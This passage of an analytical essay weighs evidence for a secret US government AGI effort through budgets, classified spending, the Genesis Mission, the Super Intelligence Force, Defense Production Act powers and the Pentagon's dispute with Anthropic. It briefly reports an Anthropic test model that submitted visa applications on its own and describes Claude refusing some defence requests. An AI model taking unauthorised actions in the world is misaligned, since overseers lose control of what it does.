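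The Manus case is a poor example of a state holding on to its AGI researchers. At launch, the product ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so its founders were not a frontier training team. The reported travel bans came during a dispute over a sale to an American company and gave officials leverage over the people who could undo the sale. Fear of losing a promising company is enough to explain the bans.

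Since 2022, Taiwan has required people who work on certain key technologies with government funding to get permission before they visit mainland China. Taiwan worries that China will recruit Taiwanese chip engineers, and nobody takes the rule as evidence that Taiwan is building AGI.

DeepSeek is the harder case, because a state effort and a fear of poaching would both lead to restrictions on the same people. What its researchers did afterwards favours fear of poaching. They went on publishing papers under their own names, including one on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, and the company kept releasing models with downloadable weights. A government that had taken over the work to gain a secret advantage would have had little reason to let Americans read the methods. Fear of recruitment, arrest or careless talk would explain why officials let the researchers publish but kept them from meeting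 Americans.

The reports would be stronger evidence of a project if officials formally designated researchers at private AI companies as handlers of state secrets. The secrecy law would then apply to them, including its limits on travel after they leave the job, and researchers who tried to change employers would soon learn that it did. The evidence would be stronger still if their names then disappeared from their companies' papers.

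## Budgets and lines of command

Researchers in a state AGI effort would need salaries, computers and someone with the authority to tell them what to build. US agencies cannot legally spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so the funding for any sizeable US effort has to be somewhere in the federal budget. Depending on how the effort is funded, outsiders may still learn of it late or not at all.

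### From request to payment

Agencies begin planning their budgets about a year and a half before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. Congress responds to the president's request with two kinds of law. An authorization law sets up or continues a programme and recommends a sum for it, but the programme cannot pay anyone until an appropriation law supplies the money.

| Step | Usual timing | What outsiders can see |
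|---|---|---|
| Agencies bargain with the White House budget office | The months before the request | Only leaks |
| The president sends the request | Due in early February, often later | Detailed papers on unclassified programmes, and totals for intelligence |
| Congress authorizes | Usually December for defence | The law and its funding tables, without the classified annex |
| Congress appropriates | Due by 1 October, usually months late | The law and an explanatory statement, with little detail on classified programmes |
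| The budget office releases the money to agencies | Within about a month of the law | A notice within two business days, except for classified programmes |
| The agency awards a contract | A few months to more than a year | Calls for bids, and a daily Pentagon list of unclassified awards above $7.5 million |
| The contractor works and the Treasury pays | Months to years | Monthly Treasury totals, and intelligence totals after the year ends |

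Someone who decided in mid-2026 to start a programme this way would include it in the February 2027 budget request. If Congress appropriated the money in early 2028 and the agency took six months to award a contract, work would begin in mid-2028, two years after the decision. Appropriations that late are common. Congress passed the fiscal 2026 defence appropriation in early February 2026, four months into the fiscal year.

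When Congress is late with the annual budget, it usually passes a stopgap law that holds agencies to the previous year's spending and bars most new programmes. The White House can ask for exceptions, and its list normally becomes public. An exception for AI computing on that list would be a fairly strong sign of urgency, because officials would be saying that the purchase could not wait a few months.

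A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably start with money it already had. Officials can move funds to a different purpose within one account (reprogramming) or, if a law allows it, to another account (a transfer). The Pentagon needs the agreement of several congressional committees for large shifts, and it later publishes the unclassified ones.

In May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a $9 billion request for American spy agencies, intended partly for data centres that could power and cool Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Congress still had to approve the request. Meanwhile, the administration was reprogramming $800 million to get computing capacity sooner. The $800 million is the better guide to urgency, because officials thought it could not wait for a vote. The reported purpose was to sift intelligence and find overlooked intercepts, which means running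 finished models. The same chips can also train new models, so the agencies' purpose can't be inferred from the hardware alone.

### Where the money could disappear

The Constitution requires the government to publish accounts of its spending, but nobody has managed to enforce that against the intelligence agencies. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a taxpayer had no standing to sue over the CIA's secret budget. The total intelligence budget became public only in 1997, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. It was $26.6 billion, according to a history by the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for its release. The same history records that intelligence funding grew by 125% in real terms between 1980 and 1989, while the total was still secret.

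The US government now publishes two totals for intelligence spending each year, one for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the main spy agencies, and one for the Military Intelligence Program. The Pentagon released the military figure for fiscal 2026, $30.9 billion, on 30 October 2026, as Newsroom America noted. Money spent in October 2025 therefore appeared in a public total about 13 months later, and the total doesn't show what the money bought.

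The defence budget contains lines with code names or titles such as "Classified Programs". In recent years the Air Force's request has included more than $40 billion that it passes on to other agencies. A 1949 law lets the CIA receive money from other agencies' appropriations despite the usual limits on transfers. The army used budget headings to hide the cost of the atomic bomb in a similar way during the Second World War, but the existence of today's arrangements is publicly known.

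Congress's detailed instructions on intelligence spending are also secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has public sections on subjects such as a technology fellowship and a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, but the sums for individual programmes go into a classified schedule, which members of Congress can read in a secure room. For the most sensitive Pentagon programmes, the defence secretary can skip the normal reports and brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees.

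The simplest way to pay for a secret training run is probably through an existing cloud contract. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on a shared contract worth up to $9 billion, and the CIA has a similar arrangement. An agency can order computing under such a contract without advertising for bids again. In the accounts, a secret training run might look much like an order for file storage. But the ceiling limits how much can be spent this way, because the whole Pentagon draws on the same $9 billion over several years.

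All of this hides money better from the public than from Congress, whose committee staff see most classified spending. After the November 2026 elections, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the new Democratic majorities would probably investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. Opposition committee chairs could refuse to fund a classified budget line even though they could not publish it, and disputes over unexplained refusals tend to leak.

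### How large a hidden effort could be

The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2026. Adding the $30.9 billion that the Pentagon reported as its final military intelligence budget gives $112.8 billion. This total is rough because it combines a request with a final budget.

Developers do not publish the cost of a frontier training run. If a run uses 300,000 current AI chips for 100 days at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it costs $2.16 billion. Experiments and failed runs usually take more computing than the final run, so a full year of research might cost four times as much, or about $8.6 billion. Building a one-gigawatt data centre over two years would cost more, about $25 billion a year at a rough industry figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips.

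| Spending in one year | Amount | Share of $112.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The reprogramming reported in May 2026 | $0.8 billion | 0.7% |
| One training run, on the assumptions above | $2.2 billion | 1.9% |
| A year of research that includes the run | $8.6 billion | 7.7% |
| The computing request reported in May 2026 | $9 billion | 8% |
| Building a one-gigawatt data centre | $25 billion | 22% |
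| A programme on the scale of Apollo | $100 billion | 89% |

Outsiders would not notice $2 billion of AGI spending in the intelligence budget. They would also struggle to notice $9 billion, because the budget grew by an average of about 9% a year in the 1980s, and the same rate today would add roughly $10 billion in one year. A $25 billion data centre would be much harder to hide. Either the published total would jump, or satellites and other programmes would have to shrink by about a fifth, and their contractors would complain. An Apollo-scale effort could not fit at all. The whole defence budget has more room, since $25 billion is only 2.5% of its roughly $1 trillion, but using it would mean telling more officials and committees.

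The table is based on the assumption that the government pays for everything. If it worked through companies under contract, their investors could pay for the data centre while an agency paid a fee for access and some say over the research. A $2 billion fee would be too small to notice in the total, even if the company was spending $50 billion. An unremarkable intelligence budget is therefore decent evidence against a secret government laboratory with its own machines, but hardly any evidence against a secret contract.

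### Shares and guarantees

A government can also gain influence over a company by owning part of it. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It used grants and other funds already promised to Intel, so Congress did not have to vote on the shares. The government took no board seat and agreed to side with Intel's directors in most votes. Two months earlier, it had acquired a single "golden share" in US Steel at no cost. That share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad.

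A golden share in a frontier developer would be stronger evidence of mobilization than a passive stake. A passive stake would give the Treasury a profit if the company did well, but a golden share could let officials veto who uses a model or where the company trains it, which is part of the control that a state AGI effort requires. Terms that let officials set research goals would be stronger evidence still, because a veto can only block decisions. A large stake would be hard to buy quietly, because 10% of a company valued at $1 trillion costs $100 billion at the market price, and other investors would have to know about it.

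Loan guarantees are cheaper because the government normally records only its expected loss on them. If it guaranteed $50 billion of borrowing and expected to lose 5%, Congress would need to appropriate only $2.5 billion. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that federal backing could help pay for AI infrastructure. She soon withdrew the remark, Altman said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. A government would ordinarily guarantee such loans to keep a strategic industry solvent, so the conditions attached to a loan would be better evidence of a push to build AGI than the loan itself.

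### A command or a committee

An outsider can tell from spending that a government is buying something, but has to look at how officials are organized to learn whether anyone is in charge of building AGI. That organization is usually easier to see than the spending. A command has one named head who can settle disputes and controls the budget. It also has power over other agencies, since chips, clearances and sites belong to different departments, and a deadline for a technical goal that engineers could fail to reach. A committee typically has several chairs, borrowed staff and a due date for a report. General Groves had nearly all the features of a command in 1942, and President Kennedy gave Apollo a deadline of the end of the decade.

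Four American arrangements from 2025 and 2026 are natural candidates for the comparison: the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 and the Super Intelligence Force.

| Test | Genesis Mission | Steering Committee | Memorandum 11 | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | The Energy Secretary, under the president's science adviser | Two co-chairs | Agency heads, each for their own agency | The Director of National Intelligence, part-time |
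| A budget | A share of Energy Department funds | None of its own | The agencies' budgets | None announced |
| Power over other agencies | Coordination | Only inside the Pentagon | The president's orders to national security agencies | Recommendations |
| A technical goal | An AI platform for science | A policy on future AI, including AGI | Faster use of commercial models | American leadership, undefined |
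| A deadline | 270 days for a first demonstration | A report by 31 January 2027 | Dates for administrative steps | A report in 120 days |

The Genesis Mission comes closest to a command to build artificial general intelligence. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Secretary must build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud systems, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Scientists will use it to train models for particular fields and to create AI agents that test hypotheses. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform, in fields such as fusion and microelectronics. The order set a deadline of 270 days, or 21 August 2026,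 to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

That is a real engineering goal with a date, but the goal is better science, and the order never mentions AGI. The order also has little authority over money. It provides no funds itself, and seven of its clauses make the work depend on what Congress has appropriated. White House officials told Fortune (2025) that the funding came from the tax and spending law of July 2025. That law gave the department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and to begin "seed efforts" on self-improving models for science and engineering. That amount would pay for about one week of the 100-day training run assumed above, even though the phrase sounds like AGI research. In December 2025 the department announced investments of more than $320 million, so over half of the money had to come from its other funds.

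The president sent Congress his fiscal 2026 request months before he created the Mission, so the fiscal 2027 request was the first that could name it. A budget line that grew into the billions would be a stronger sign than the comparison with the Manhattan Project, as would a change to the list of problems. The secretary revises that list every year, and officials could add general-purpose AI to it without a new order from the president. Secrecy would be a weak sign, because the order already requires the platform to meet classification rules and the department has always done secret work.

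The Steering Committee, by contrast, has a legal mandate that covers AGI but no means of building it. Section 1535 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, required the defence secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026 under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than today's, including any that approach or achieve AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and study what adversaries are doing. Congress scheduled it to close at the end of 2027. A department that expects to buy or face AGI needs such a policy as much as one that plans to build it. But the committee makes senior officers more likely to recognize an opportunity to start a programme, and its report may show whether they want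 one.

Memorandum 11 has more force because it carries the president's direct orders to the national security agencies. According to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence*, it replaced President Biden's memorandum on the same subject, ordered agencies to quickly adopt models from several vendors, and required a large build-out of high-security computing to run AI at scale. DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that the memorandum directs the FBI and the intelligence director's office to form "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier developers.

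Most of that is what a government would do if it wanted to buy AI quickly rather than build it. Buying from several vendors keeps an agency from depending on any one of them, whereas a state effort to build AGI would eventually have to concentrate scarce chips and researchers. The computing is the exception, because agencies could later use it for training. Its cost would already be in the budget, so outsiders would see no new request if that happened.

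### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the order directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", but doesn't give the new term a technical definition. Before the order, the word "superintelligence" in a budget document or job advertisement would have been worth investigating. Now it may refer to any AI system, including a chatbot that sorts tax forms, so searching for the word is no longer a quick way to detect an AGI project.

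On the same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as self-regulation. Five days later the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, to keep America in the lead and protect the public's interests. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Consulting such a wide range of groups would be unusual for a secret weapons project.

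Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who oversees Pentagon research, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. The members named here all have other jobs, and the White House has announced neither a budget nor a permanent staff for the Force. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorized it.

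The charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, limits the Force to existing legal powers, and officials expect industry to take the main responsibility for managing risks. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the Force will not act as a research laboratory.

Its record so far fits that description. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director oversee the accord. The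 Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the Force's leaders warned companies not to delay reporting such events. They discussed no new laws or rules.

The Justice Department also created a task force to work with Clayton's. The new task force took over the staff and open cases of an earlier AI group, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its job is to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits, so it adds lawyers to the wider effort, not people who can train models.

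Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. These are the first firm deadlines from the Force's work with the companies, and all concern oversight.

### Preparation or coordination

One reason to read these bodies as preparation is that a president who decided to build AGI would need the officials involved. Clayton helps to set the budget for the spy agencies and can move limited sums between their programmes, though shifts of $150 million or more generally need the consent of the department that loses the money. Michael oversees military research. Kupor's office is setting up the reserve of outside AI experts. Ferguson's agency could object if rival developers pooled their work,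 so a consortium would need his cooperation. These officials now have a charter that lets the Force continue past 120 days or hand its functions to a permanent agency. Clayton's explanation was that "the risk of not being first is high", and supporters of an AGI programme would make the same argument.

However, the Force has no assignment to build anything and no money to do so. Any government responding to hacking by AI agents and a shortage of experts would also bring together intelligence, defence, competition and personnel. The administration chose voluntary commitments and did not interfere with the companies' research plans. It would be strange for officials secretly running a programme to spend time on the consultations and audits, although they could do both.

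Coordination explains the known facts better than preparation does, but the facts are consistent with both because most of the useful early steps are the same. Suppose a government with a state AGI effort would create a public body like the Force 90% of the time, and a worried government without one would do so 70% of the time. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which would raise the probability of a state AGI effort from 10% to 12.5%. The Genesis Mission, the Steering Committee and the memorandum add less evidence than three independent signs would, because they all stem from the same worry about China and the speed of AI progress.

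The budget calendar is a better test. The Force's 120 days, counted from 15 October, end on 12 February 2027. The president's request for fiscal 2028 is due on 1 February, and agencies settle most of its contents before the new year. If the request includes several billion dollars for a new AI office or for government training runs, officials will have decided on that spending before the Force gave its advice. If the Force recommends such an office and the request has no money for it, the next regular chance to fund it comes a year later. Before then, the sign would be another reprogramming.

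## Emergency powers and compulsory orders to industry

If US officials cannot wait for a budget, or other customers have already bought the chips they need, they can order companies to serve the government first. Most of this power comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Presidents have since used the act for vaccines, munitions and infant formula, so invoking it is weak evidence of a state AGI effort. Which part of the act a president uses, and on which companies, is more informative.

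### What the act allows

Title I of the US Defense Production Act covers priority orders and allocation. A company that receives a priority order must generally accept it, and must fill it ahead of commercial orders if it could not otherwise deliver on time. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. These orders are routine, and the Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 a year.

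Allocation, in which officials decide how to divide a whole market's supply, is much rarer. For example, they could tell chipmakers to set aside a fifth of their output. Before controlling a civilian market in this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs by other means would seriously disrupt civilian supply.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, subsidize production or promise to buy what they make. The act has received at least $13.1 billion in funding since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone, including $18.8 billion for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for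 one shortage normally need an act of Congress, but the president can waive that rule, as President Trump did in April 2026 for several energy programmes. The Pentagon also relied on Title III in July 2025 when it agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, although the title doesn't mention buying shares. Officials could try to buy a stake in an AI developer the same way.

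Recent spending under the Defense Production Act has had little to do with AI. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes funding for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) covers a plan to increase fuel refining.

Title VII lets the government question companies about what they can produce, and officials must usually keep the answers confidential. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. A survey of who holds AI chips, and how quickly they could free them for other work, would help the government prepare for a state AGI effort.

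The same title lets competitors make voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law. President Trump authorized such agreements for munitions in June 2026. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the Pentagon official in charge, Michael Cadenazzi, had been working on an agreement since around September. A similar agreement among frontier developers to pool chips and researchers would be a strong sign of a consortium. It would be hard to hide because the Attorney General, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must first publish a finding that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work.

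### In force until 11 December

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed in October 2025, and in November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A later extension ran to 30 September. President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September 2026. The text that the Senate Appropriations Committee posted in August, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the expiry date to 11 December.

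The act was therefore in force at the start of December 2026 but due to expire within days. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes another stopgap as apparently inevitable, and the White House suggested one lasting until 31 March. Congress had not agreed on one as of 1 December, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

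If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government would still have power over suppliers. The act's provisions on voluntary agreements have no expiry date, and neither does the one that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying it. Military priority orders can also rest on older laws, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses. President George H. W. Bush invoked that section in January 1991, after the Defense Production Act had lapsed shortly before the Gulf War.

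In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 but narrow Title I. It would let the president use priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Representative Warren Davidson proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would also limit control of a civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. The defence bill stalled in the Senate in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

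If the narrower version became law, an emergency declaration would be another sign for outsiders to watch for. The president could easily make one, since it takes only a signature and dozens are already in force.

### A DX order for AI chips

Suppose the Pentagon wants 300,000 AI chips within three months for a secret training run. It can give the order one of two priority ratings. A DO rating puts the order ahead of commercial orders, and a DX rating puts it ahead of DO orders as well. NDIA, a defence industry association, notes that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating and very few programmes have a DX rating.

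To get a DX rating, a Pentagon office nominates its programme and submits a written justification, under the procedure in the Department of Defense's *DoD 4400.1-M* (2002). The Defense Logistics Agency states that the Defense Secretary must explicitly approve the rating. A contracting officer then writes it on the order, along with delivery dates, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the priority rules. The rating combines DX with a code for the kind of programme. The code for electronic and communications equipment is A7, so this order might read DX-A7.

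The server maker that receives the order has ten working days to accept or reject it. If it accepts, it must put the same rating on its own orders for chips, memory and cables, and its suppliers must do the same with theirs. Lockheed Martin (2025) teaches its suppliers that a subcontract or purchase order can be a rated order, just as a government contract can. When Nvidia receives a rated order, it must deliver the chips on time even if that delays commercial customers' orders.

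The rating does not legally bind factories abroad. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and South Korean companies make most of the specialized memory. These companies might help voluntarily, and TSMC has begun producing AI chips in Arizona, but an American rating would mainly change who receives the finished chips rather than production capacity.

The delays might be small. If Nvidia shipped 600,000 chips a month (an invented figure), the order would take one-sixth of three months' output. If Nvidia spread the shortage evenly, a cloud company expecting 60,000 chips a month would be 30,000 short after three months, or about two weeks behind. Nvidia could instead protect its largest customers and make smaller ones wait longer. A rated order for cloud computing would be filled faster, because the provider could move another customer's work off existing machines.

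A DO rating would have the same effect on these commercial customers. A DX rating would add anything only if other military orders were competing for the same chips, or for scarce items such as transformers. A state AGI effort might therefore never need a DX rating, so the absence of one for AI is weaker evidence against such an effort than it seems.

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. In the same report, it asked Congress to provide multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to direct the Defense Secretary to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The Pentagon gives DX ratings to programmes, so in practice somebody would first have had to create or choose a programme to rate. No official appears to have announced a DX rating for any AI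 programme by early December 2026.

### Where the order would show

| Trace | Who could see it | What officials could hide |
|---|---|---|
| List of DX programmes | Anyone, once the Pentagon updates it | The name of a classified programme |
| Rating on purchase orders | Every supplier that receives one | The purpose and final user |
| Yearly report on Title I | Congressional committees | Classified details, from the public |
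| Company filings | Investors, weeks or months later | The customer behind a supply shortage |
| Delivery times | Delayed customers | The reason for the delay |

A new AI programme would stand out on the DX list because the list is short. In the mid-2000s a senior official removed more than a dozen programmes, leaving seven, according to Inside Defense. But the version outsiders can read may be out of date. The Department of Defense (2011) published one version in August 2011. Another (Department of Defense, 2022) is dated 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it would not include any programme the Secretary has approved since.

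Officials could classify the main contract, but suppliers without clearances would still need an unclassified order with the priority rating on it. A memory company that saw the rating DX-A7 would know that the order was urgent and involved electronics, but not whether it was for an AI data centre or a radar. Wartime suppliers to the Manhattan Project also handled urgent orders without knowing their purpose. A supplier that knew the number of chips as well as the rating could infer more, because few military systems other than AI data centres need 300,000.

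Company filings would probably come too late to give warning. A listed chipmaker must tell investors about events that materially affect its business, but it could truthfully report only "supply constraints". Its direct customer would often be a server maker, so its list of large customers might not include the Pentagon. A 1977 law also lets an agency head with presidential authority exempt a company helping with national security from some accounting controls.

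Customers whose chips were delayed would have the best reason to investigate. If several cloud companies had late deliveries in the same month while Nvidia's total output held steady, they might suspect a government order, because a factory problem would usually reduce total output as well.

### The 2023 reporting rule

President Biden used the Defense Production Act's power to collect information as the legal basis for the AI reporting rule in his October 2023 executive order. Developers had to report plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and how they would protect its weights. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform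 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

Critics argued that a wartime production law did not authorize ongoing supervision of commercial software. Supporters answered that officials cannot assess an industry's capacity for national defence without asking what it can make. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports, but it had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

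Officials would have learned through the rule where the largest clusters were and who was guarding the best models, which a government planning a state AGI effort would want to know. But the rule was public and gave them no claim on the computing capacity. The government probably wanted to monitor dangerous models rather than build AGI, use existing models on its own terms or punish a supplier. A confidential survey limited to spare chips and how soon their owners could release them would be harder to explain as safety regulation.

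### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned existing models. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses". In late February 2026, news outlets reported that he had given the company until the end of the week to agree. If it refused, he would either invoke the Defense Production Act to make it comply or designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger.

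Hegseth chose the designation on 27 February, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

A court might have blocked an order under the act. The priority rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model for more uses, and that "terms of sale" meant things like price and payment. No court has settled this because Hegseth never placed the order.

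The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk led to two cases under different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's action in March and ruled in August that the designation was unlawful. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing them and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. The law in that case focuses on adversaries and malicious acts.

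The other law covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under that law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

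The judges also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treated openly stated restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for defence work, but it does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. The San Francisco ruling remained in effect, and the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with its conclusions about the other law. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

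The ultimatum looks like an attempt to use an existing model on the government's terms. PJ Media reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments and intercepted material, so officials had a practical complaint. The designation looks more like punishment, at least in part, because the Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from a competitor. The appeals court's narrower reading is plausible for the department's own systems but does not explain why the president told every agency to stop using Claude.

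None of the reported demands concerned what Anthropic should train next, who should work on it or where its chips should go. Driving away a leading developer is some evidence against a state AGI effort that includes that company, but hardly any evidence about one built around its competitors.

### Do threats lead to nationalization?

Some observers think such threats are the first stage of nationalization. A company that has watched a competitor lose its contracts may accept the next demand, and later demands could cover its research as well as how its models are used. The state could then direct frontier developers without owning them. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon and Anthropic's promises of early access after the export letter in June both fit this pattern.

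Executives discussed the possibility soon after the designation. Sam Altman, answering questions on X, said it might be better for a government to build AGI but thought this unlikely on the current path. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells software to the military, warned that technology companies would provoke nationalization if they both eliminated office jobs and refused to help the armed forces. Both men have a commercial interest in close cooperation between the government and their companies. Their remarks show that executives take the possibility seriously, but they are weak evidence that officials have a plan.

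A government has little reason to use compulsory orders when companies will agree to what it wants. The companies that supply the Pentagon's classified systems accepted its terms by contract, and most of the later arrangements for testing and audits were voluntary. Compulsory orders also bring lawsuits, and researchers who object can resign. A state AGI effort could therefore begin with contracts that developers welcome and never need compulsion, so the absence of compulsory orders is only slight evidence that no effort exists.

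An AI developer willing to work with the government might still want it to compel suppliers. A priority rating on the developer's contract could get it chips ahead of its competitors, and would legally protect the chipmaker if delayed customers sued. During the Covid pandemic, the US government put priority ratings on contracts with vaccine makers that were already cooperating, which helped them obtain scarce supplies. The government could therefore issue orders to chip and equipment suppliers early in a state effort, even if it didn't issue orders to AI developers until late in the effort, or at all.

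Open seizure of an AI developer would be a late sign, but hard to miss. In April 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and announced it on radio and television. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, partly because he had not used the procedures Congress provided for seizing plants. A president who wanted to seize an AI developer today could try to do so under section 18, by placing a compulsory order for the armed forces and waiting for the company to refuse. The company's staff and investors would probably know about the seizure the same day, and the company could challenge it in court.

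## Computing capacity held for the state

A state AGI effort would need many AI chips, which are hard to hide in large numbers because they need so much power and cooling. Outsiders can therefore find the chips more easily than most other parts of a secret programme, but it is much harder to learn that a government has reserved them.

### Four ways to hold it

A government can own the machines, let companies build data centres on its land, rent capacity in commercial data centres, or order companies to hand capacity over.

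| Way of holding capacity | First public trace | Time until the chips are available |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own machines | A budget request or call for bids | About five years for the largest US machine, less than one for some newer plans |
| Data centres on government land | A notice inviting developers | One to four years after construction starts |
| Rented commercial capacity | A contract notice, or nothing | Days if the chips are already running, months if not |
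| Compulsory allocation | A supplier's paperwork or a delayed customer | Weeks to months |

The slow ways of acquiring computing capacity leave the most records. The Energy Department announced the contract for El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, in August 2019, and the machine was not fully running until late 2024. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation for large AI data centres at just over one year to about 3.6 years.

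A developer usually asks the utility for power first, often years ahead. It then applies for planning approval, and for air permits if it plans to burn gas on site. Next it lays foundations, builds a substation and installs cooling equipment, and finally the chips. SpaceX's proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, is already public knowledge, though it is still near the start of this sequence. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports a request for up to 6 gigawatts, $3.6 billion in grid upgrades and a county vote set for 9 December, which Arizona's attorney general wanted to delay.

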